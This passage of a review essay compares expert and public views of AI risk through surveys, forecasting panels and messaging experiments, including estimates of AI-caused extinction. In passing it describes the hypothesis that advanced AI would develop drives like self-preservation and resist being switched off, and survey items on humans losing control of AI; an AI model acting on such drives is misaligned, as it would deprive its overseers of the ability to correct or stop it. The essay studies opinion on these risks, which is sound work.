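| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the low figure for existential risk to argue that long-term, speculative dangers get too much attention. They think most AI researchers see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it. In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. When the team gave researchers a list of possible harms, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. These were also the British public's top three in a 2023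 government survey.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk, but the fear of trusting high-stakes decisions to an AI without knowing that it was aligned with human interests counted as alignment and control. Loss of human agency was a separate category, with 1.0%. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, which would put them between jobs and misinformation. A researcher whose main worry was AI weapons may well have been counted under malicious use, so the answers are closer to the Delphi list than they look.

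Asking people what worries them most also can't show how likely they think a disaster is. A researcher might give human extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or about 5% of those invited, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses after dropping some. They assume that the respondents were not perfectly representative, and note that a similar survey of AI scientists had a response rate of 8%.

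The survey's age is a bigger problem. It ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, before AI agents could work for hours on their own and before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. About half of the researchers (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work, was inevitable. Those who did were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). If two years of rapid progress have persuaded more researchers that AGI is coming, a repeat of the survey would probably find more of them worried about losing control of it. The change might not be large, since even most of those who thought AGI was inevitable named other main worries.

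### Putting a number on the worst outcomes

The best-known survey asking experts how likely AI is to cause an extreme disaster dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at major conferences or in journals. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

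O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, that a single number conceals how uncertain and divided they are, and that an organization focused on existential risk ran it. Grace's team had tried to limit self-selection by paying participants and revealing little about the questions in the invitation. They had also asked the extinction question in several forms, and the answers were inconsistent. When they asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. That was higher than the median for the broader question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

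The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, has run two projects that put similar questions to experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good predictions. In a 2022 tournament, 169 participants tried to make accurate forecasts and to persuade one another. Since then the institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it questions repeatedly over three years. The latest wave for which it has published risk forecasts ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The answers vary enormously with the outcome and the date:

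| Who answered | Outcome | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
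| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

The Delphi figure is a mean and the others are medians. The LEAP experts, who considered a much larger disaster, gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

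LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, though multiplying medians is rough. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone causing a death toll 20,000 times as large over a slightly shorter period. This may be partly because the LEAP question covered a single event, while the Delphi experts could add up losses over five years. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, a loose standard that both 2% and 20% can meet.

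The LEAP forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked people deliberately weaponizing AI lower, alongside transport accidents. They also took the concentration of political power seriously. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

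The danger these figures imply depends on how fast AI improves. In late 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts in the same report fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. If the leaders are closer to the truth, the danger is greater, because the panel's estimates of the risk of catastrophe are at least five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress.

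Forecasting panels also have problems. For one early LEAP question, experts predicted how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, and the institute presented their answers as probabilities for the pace itself. But expecting a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

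It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had differed about eightfold, and the scores give little reason to prefer either estimate. The institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that it hopes questions due to be settled in 2030 will show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

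### Who answers, and what they already believe

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an extreme example, in which the audience of an event about AI at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 extinction question. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers. The audience members were not experts, and AI had advanced since 2023, but people who spend an evening on AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. Self-selection probably affects expert surveys too, though less strongly, and it can shift results in either direction. An invitation to discuss AI risk attracts people who study it, while an invitation to everyone who has posted a paper on AI reaches many who have hardly thought about it.

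Experts disagree even within a single panel. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So a panel with a median forecast of 5% may include one person who is nearly certain that nothing will happen and another who expects disaster.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about existential risk from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. The respondents fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that they could control, thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed that we can always switch off a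 misbehaving AI. The other group saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation.

Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a researcher can take a risk seriously and still think others exaggerate it.

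Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. This is the theory that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The gap in views was wider for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of people familiar with that idea agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

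Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the study, who knew the terms and worried more. They were also slightly less familiar than other respondents with some standard ideas in machine learning.

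If skepticism came mainly from ignorance, explaining the arguments should reduce it. Field gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to show that the texts had an effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a skeptic might think after studying the subject in depth.

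## Where the public and experts agree and differ

Most surveys so far have questioned either experts or the public, but a few researchers have asked both groups the same questions. They found that the public worries more than experts about most everyday harms, contrary to the common simplification that experts worry more about AI. The two groups largely agree about which effects of AI are worse than others.

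### 71 scenarios for the next ten years

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,100 German residents with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them also from Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 of them, picked at random, on how likely the scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

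On average, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 vs. 35) and more benefit (15 vs. −5), and they thought the scenarios more likely (25 vs. 13). Their overall rating was still slightly negative, at −4, compared with −20 for the public. Because the list includes many alarming scenarios, the gap between the groups is more informative than the absolute scores.

The two groups put the scenarios in a similar order. Across the 71, the experts' verdicts and the public's had a correlation of 0.86, so a scenario that experts disliked more than most was usually one that the public disliked more than most. These eleven include some of the largest disagreements:

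| Scenario | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Verdict: experts | Verdict: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 50 | 4 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 | 39 | −15 |
| AI administers justice | 40 | 65 | −12 | −43 |
| AI is a family member | 0 | 29 | −17 | −32 |
| AI creates valuable art that people trade | −24 | −11 | 3 | −16 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 44 | 57 | −51 | −46 |
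| AI determines warfare | 72 | 66 | −45 | −51 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 78 | 68 | −92 | −66 |
| AI writes news independently | 70 | 50 | −39 | −23 |
| AI supervises our behavior in public | 62 | 46 | −51 | −22 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 | −59 | −33 |

The public saw more risk than the experts in 54 of the 71 scenarios. The experts saw more in the other 17, which include crime, war, surveillance, biased treatment, automated news, influence by an elite and AI that can re-create itself. Many of these resemble the dangers ranked highest in the Delphi study. But only about 25 experts rated each scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

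The extreme scenarios show how differently people can interpret the word "risk". Experts gave the destruction of humanity a risk score of 31, less than half their score for AI that writes the news. They presumably scored it low because they thought it very unlikely (−76) and the question asked about the risk to themselves, not because they thought extinction would be less severe. The public also thought it unlikely, but less so (−20), and scored its risk at 42.

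Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than the experts about threats like this one, but their figures show the opposite. Experts rated the destruction of humanity at −81, and the public rated it at −43. It is hard to believe that ordinary Germans object only moderately to the end of humanity. Some panel members were probably answering carelessly or avoiding the ends of the scale, even though the researchers had removed 254 people for rushing, not finishing or failing an attention check. The researchers see the wider spread of the experts' ratings as a sign of more nuanced judgment, but careless answers from the public would produce the same pattern by pulling every average toward the middle. They would also make the public look less worried about the worst scenarios than it is. Careless answers can't explain why the public saw more risk overall, since its average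 was further from the midpoint than the experts'.

The study also found that experts give risk less weight than the public does. The researchers tested how well each person's average ratings for risk and benefit predicted their overall verdict on AI. Risk carried about half the weight of benefit among the public (0.36 against 0.70) and about a third among experts (0.20 against 0.62).

This finding depends on comparing people with one another. In an appendix, the researchers compared scenarios instead, and risk had almost the same weight for the public (0.50) and the experts (0.48). Benefit had slightly more weight for the experts (0.80 against 0.71). So experts mark down a dangerous scenario about as much as the public does, but an expert who sees more danger in AI than other experts do won't necessarily think much worse of it.

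### American adults and conference speakers

Pew Research Center ran a larger comparison in the United States, which it published in April 2025. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report on surveys of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The team found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering. Nobody has reliable figures on what AI experts are like as a group, so Pew could not weight their answers, and the percentages describe only those who replied. These are some of the results, including figures from two other chapters of the report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues' *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for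 AI’s next 20 years*:

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will improve medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
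| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| AI will harm elections | 50% | 61% |
| AI will harm the news people get | 51% | 56% |
| More worried that regulation will be too lax than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

The public and experts differ most on work and medicine, where the public is more pessimistic. Experts are at least as worried as the public about information, bias and elections. The public is more worried than experts about people using AI to impersonate others and misuse of personal data, though most experts are highly worried about those too.

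Pew's question about major harm came closest to asking about catastrophic risk, and 46% of the experts called such harm unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. "Major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so the answers don't measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. They do show that people who publish and speak about AI are not generally more frightened of it than the public.

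*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how likely and how damaging 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters thought 18 large-scale risks were. These included discrimination, economic harm, terrorist weapons, an AI arms race and threats to human existence. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

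O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers fits the same pattern. According to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, compared with 13% of the British public. But 77% of researchers and 68% of the public thought AI made misinformation worse, and 65% of researchers and 71% of the public were troubled by technology companies using personal data without consent.

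Elected officials seem closer to the public than to the experts. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 county and town officials in 2022 and again in 2023. In 2023, 55% expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative and 22% expected it to be positive. A year earlier, the two shares had been about equal.

The idea that experts worry more than the public probably comes from specialists in AI risk, such as those on the Delphi panel. They are a small part of the field, and researchers ask them about catastrophes that pollsters seldom mention to the public. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 scientists who work on AI and looked for groups with similar patterns of views about risk. This describes a divided field better than a single percentage, which can hide very different outlooks.

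Experts and the public may want much the same safety standards for AI. In an Australian survey, 94% of people wanted AI to meet the safety standards of aviation, though this is easy to agree with, and few respondents can have known what those standards are. Saeri and colleagues also compare AI with aviation. They point out that passengers are exposed to crashes, while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them and are held to that by mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability. Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI new or missing.

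### Matching rejected uses to ranked risks

None of these comparisons explains why AI lovers appear on one list and developer races on the other, because none of them asked directly about either. One way to see what happened is to take the uses that people reject most strongly in the rating studies and polls and find the nearest of the Delphi study's 24 risks:

| Use or danger | Public judgment | Nearest Delphi risk | Expert judgment |
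|---|---|---|---|
| **Both lists** | | | |
| AI deciding on a nuclear launch | 1.31 out of 7 for acceptability | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% chance of catastrophe |
| AI writing political propaganda | 57% say never acceptable | Disinformation and influence | A top-three concern for 22.1% |
| AI monitoring citizens for dissent | 49% say never acceptable | Disinformation and influence | A top-three concern for 22.1% |
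| **Mainly the public's** | | | |
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 out of 7 for acceptability | Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th by severity |
| AI clergy | 5.91 out of 7 for repugnance | No close match | Not rated |
| AI art | Verdict of −16 in the German survey | Devaluation of human effort | Outside the top five |
| AI setting criminal sentences | 1.85 out of 7 for acceptability | Loss of human agency | Outside the top five |
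| **Mainly the experts'** | | | |
| Race between AI developers | Not a use | Competitive dynamics | 16.6% chance of catastrophe |
| Concentrated power | Not a use | Power centralization | 18.0% chance of catastrophe |
| Dangerous capabilities | Not a use | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% chance of catastrophe |
| Weak or slow regulation | Not a use | Governance failure | 14% chance of catastrophe |

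The dangers in the last group are conditions, while acceptability surveys cover uses of AI. A dangerous capability, for example, exists in a system before anyone uses it. Of the experts' top five risks, only weapons and cyberattacks is clearly something people do with AI. Even false information, as the Delphi study defines it, means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. Only three of the 24 risks are deliberate misuse: disinformation and influence, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud and scams. Two more, overreliance and loss of human agency, concern how ordinary people use AI or what they hand over to it. A survey of acceptable uses therefore can't measure most of what experts worry about, even if its participants share those worries.

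Researchers could turn some of these conditions into acts, for example by asking whether it is acceptable for a company to skip safety tests because a rival is about to release a product. Participants in Eriksson and colleagues' study strongly rejected forcing an AI to work beyond its safety limits, which suggests that people can condemn recklessness with AI as readily as they condemn AI romantic partners.

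The match between these AI uses and the experts' risk categories is also loose. The Delphi study's category of overreliance includes people who trust a chatbot in a medical emergency, so its low rank is weak evidence of how experts would rate robot romance alone. AI sentencing could equally belong under unfair discrimination. AI preaching fits no category, unless relying on AI for religious guidance counts as overreliance.

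Brauner and colleagues also found that public and expert concerns overlap. The German public saw more risk than academic experts did in AI that humans can no longer control, although loss of control is usually considered an expert concern. Experts saw about as much risk as the public in AI that reduces our need for other people (47 against 45), and the two groups gave almost the same verdict on AI that controls our search for a partner (−17 and −16). Neither scenario is about loving a machine, but these results suggest that experts take intimacy seriously.

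No published study seems to have asked the same people for both a moral judgment and a graded estimate of harm on the same list of items. Eriksson and colleagues measured risk with a tick-box, which could not record how likely or how bad a harm was. Brauner and colleagues' participants rated likelihood and risk, but they also rated items as positive or negative, which is not the same as right or wrong. The table combines answers from different people to different questions, so it is an interpretation rather than a finding.

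### What the public doesn't know, and what experts don't

Differences in knowledge may explain the gap that remains when both groups answer the same question. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may lead experts to give its risks less weight, while ordinary people may be uncertain or see mostly negative coverage. But experts are sometimes more pessimistic than the public about particular occupations. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, and 38% of experts but 23% of the public expected fewer lawyers. The public was more likely than experts to expect fewer teachers.

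The evidence is mixed on whether people worry about AI because they know little about it. Brauner and colleagues review one study in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did, and another in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Similarly, in Field's survey, AI researchers who knew more about ideas from AI safety were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The effect may depend on the kind of knowledge, with people reassured by knowing what AI is good for and worried by knowing how it might go wrong.

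Experts can also be wrong about what AI will be able to do. The German public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would independently write scientific articles within ten years (44 against 19) and become more intelligent than humans (18 against −6). AI has since moved toward the public's forecast. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that AI systems could win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted, and have made new contributions to theoretical physics. The public may have been right for poor reasons, such as watching science fiction. But if experts saw less risk partly because they expected slower progress, their greater knowledge is no reason to prefer their judgment of the danger.

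Both the public and the experts thought AI was unlikely to become conscious, but the experts thought it much more unlikely (−52, against −11 for the public). No evidence so far settles which group was right.

### Values and interests

The experts and the public in Germany judged some AI uses differently even when they saw similar risk. They gave almost the same risk score to AI that decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal (56 from the experts, 58 from the public), but the public's verdict was about twice as negative (−46 against −22). For AI that destroys many jobs, the risk scores were 46 and 49, but the verdicts were 3 from the experts and −34 from the public. In both cases the experts saw more benefit.

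The experts may have been thinking about productivity and the public about losing their income. That could reflect different values, with experts caring more about efficiency and the public caring more about who is made worse off. Research on other technologies supports this kind of explanation. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which a lack of knowledge did not fully explain the gap in perceived risk. They also cite work on nuclear waste in which attitudes and moral values shaped people's perception of risk more than their knowledge did. Likewise, Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican local officials had similar expectations for most of AI's effects but differed considerably over what the government should do about them.

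Scientists' values may also affect how they see AI. Bao's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, considers values and media use, along with professional characteristics, as possible influences on scientists' opinions.

Experts may also like AI because they profit from it. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts and 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit them personally than to harm them. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. In the same survey, 39% of experts at private companies lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Tech Brew (2025) reports a similar split in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. Researchers in industry were more willing than the British public to let companies train AI on any publicly available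 data (25% against 20%), while academics were more likely than the public to insist on the creators' permission.

However, self-interest in this narrow sense explains only part of the general optimism. Among Pew's experts, 63% of those at private companies and 55% of those at universities expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public's figure was 17%, which is 38 points below the academics' figure, while the two groups of experts differed by only eight points. Academics also gain from AI, through grants and prestige, and people who expected it to be harmful may never have gone into the field. Those influences would be much harder to measure than a salary.

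The gender makeup of the samples explains a little of the gap between experts and the public. Men made up 78% of Brauner and colleagues' experts but less than half of their public sample, and men tend to be more positive about AI. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Counting men and women equally would lower the experts' figure from 56% to about 50%, still more than 30 points above the public's. Female experts are also three times as likely as women in general to be optimistic (36% against 12%).

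### Trust

People who distrust those in charge of a technology may fear it more, as Slovic found with nuclear power. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that a national panel of American adults, surveyed between 2023 and 2025, saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science is causing unintended consequences. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, these views are less politically polarized than views of science in general or of climate science.

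But distrust of government and companies cannot explain much of why experts in Pew's survey were more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the country, because most experts share that distrust. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, as did 53% of experts. For companies, the figures were 59% and 55%. These differences of nine and four points are small next to the 39-point gap in optimism.

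Trust might still matter in ways that these percentages don't measure. An expert who distrusts a company can inspect its model, refuse to use it or find another job, but a person has fewer options when a program rejects their loan application. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) notes that researchers had neglected how the public's view of AI's risks relates to its trust in companies, regulators and the systems themselves, so there is little evidence on this.

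Pew's results on control are consistent with this. Only 13% of adults thought they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them, compared with about half of the experts. Another 63% of adults said they never would. The two groups differ far more over trusting AI itself than over trusting companies or the government.

### The wording of the question

The public and expert lists probably differ more because of how the questions are asked than because of differences in knowledge, values, interests or trust. When researchers give both groups the same items, the groups rank them in a similar order, as with the 71 scenarios in Germany, or the three worries that topped both O'Donovan and colleagues' list and the British government's survey. The main difference is that the public is more worried about most items. The lists differ sharply only when pollsters ask the public what is wrong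 and researchers ask experts what could kill a million people.

The results on risk and benefit also suggest that judgments of wrongness depend on more than these two considerations. In Brauner and colleagues' data, risk and benefit accounted for about 96% of the differences between scenarios in the public's verdicts on whether a development would be "positive", and about 92% in the experts'. Those verdicts are evidently close to a sum of a development's good and bad effects. In Eriksson and colleagues' study of acceptability, risk and benefit accounted for only about 70%. The two studies differ in country, list of items and statistical method, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people apply further standards when asked whether an act is acceptable.

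Experts probably apply moral standards too when the question allows it. In Brauner and colleagues' scenario in which AI "decides about our death", experts gave a risk score of 24, less than half the public's 51, but judged the scenario slightly more negatively (−58 against −51). They may have thought it unlikely to happen to them. They may also think, like most people, that a machine shouldn't make that decision.

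## Experiments on which warnings move people

People who want stricter rules for advanced AI have to choose which harms to warn the public about. Many of them fear human extinction most, but they could instead warn about harms that people already recognize, such as lost jobs or children becoming attached to chatbots. Some critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from those present harms. Others, including some who fear extinction themselves, say that such warnings don't move most of the public. Researchers have tested both claims.

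### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. The editorial called stories about existential risk fearmongering, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper critical of it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further and accuses AI executives of talking up future dangers to shift attention from current ones. It notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to one. Agar and Vilaça discuss extinction warnings in terms of a "finite pool of worry", the idea that people who worry more about one danger worry less about others.

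*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, run between February and June 2024. Two took place in the United States, and the third was split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

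Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes and present harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be. These are the effects of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale, compared with reading no headlines:

| Belief (scale) | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
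| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few would look significant by chance.

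The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The only sign of distraction is the effect of −0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance. Perhaps biased hiring software seemed less important to people who had just read about human extinction. But the effect did not recur in June, when the sample was larger.

Another possibility is that worries about AI reinforce one another. In February, the extinction headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for present harm. This could happen if people have one general impression of AI, as Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues concluded about moral judgments, and any bad news worsens it. But the effect was weaker in June, so these experiments are better evidence that extinction warnings don't distract people from present harms than that the two worries reinforce each other.

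In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. In his data, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to, but they rated the impact of present harms and future catastrophes about equally. So people may care less about extinction mainly because they don't expect it.

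Participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of news coverage. The main article reports only effects on beliefs, although the researchers also measured whether people would sign a petition. The article also doesn't test whether constantly hearing about deepfakes and bias might lead people to see AI as a source of ordinary, manageable problems and so dismiss talk of extinction.

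Distraction could also happen in institutions, since newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. The review leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention, and cites other researchers who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong about both individuals and institutions. He says that campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risk have benefited from each other's work even when they would not cooperate.

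### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message's score is positive if participants picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and negative if they did the reverse.

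The themes came out in this order:

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average |
| Children | Close behind, with the least variation between its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and strongest among Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality, mental health | More often rejected, though inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average, and worst or second worst in most groups |

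One unpopular message, written in the voice of a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's score. Without it, the theme scored about zero. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, but even they ranked it fourth out of six themes.

This method is good at separating messages that people would all call "somewhat convincing" on an ordinary scale, but some theme has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether any message made people more willing to act than they already were, and it didn't ask anyone to sign or send anything. The researchers' own focus groups also give a reason to doubt the top-ranked theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

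The low score for existential risk doesn't extend to every catastrophe. Weapons of mass destruction are close to the top of the experts' list in the Delphi study, and messages about them did noticeably better than messages about extinction. (They may have had some help from the news, since global security worries were high that autumn.)

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers concede that nobody has shown these mechanisms at work in warnings about AI. The first explanation is the weakest because it rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling harder to their existing beliefs. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a classic experiment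 behind the theory.

The third fits some evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, and the British government's 2023 AI safety summit hardly affected them. Searches for AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample, because it changed public opinion by showing a catastrophe that no viewer had lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of them remembered bombed cities.

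The four researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. They have a professional interest in finding that better messages would work. But they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them personally, so their main result is not one they would have wanted.

### An hour of argument

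A one-sentence message on a screen is a weak test of an argument that takes time to explain. The Harvard audience, whose estimates of the danger were already high before the event, heard it discussed for about an hour. About 180 people came to the event, held in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

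The two men report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They matched 89 people who had answered the same questions before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, will cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. That sounds like a leap, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not move at all. The newcomers moved most:

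| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
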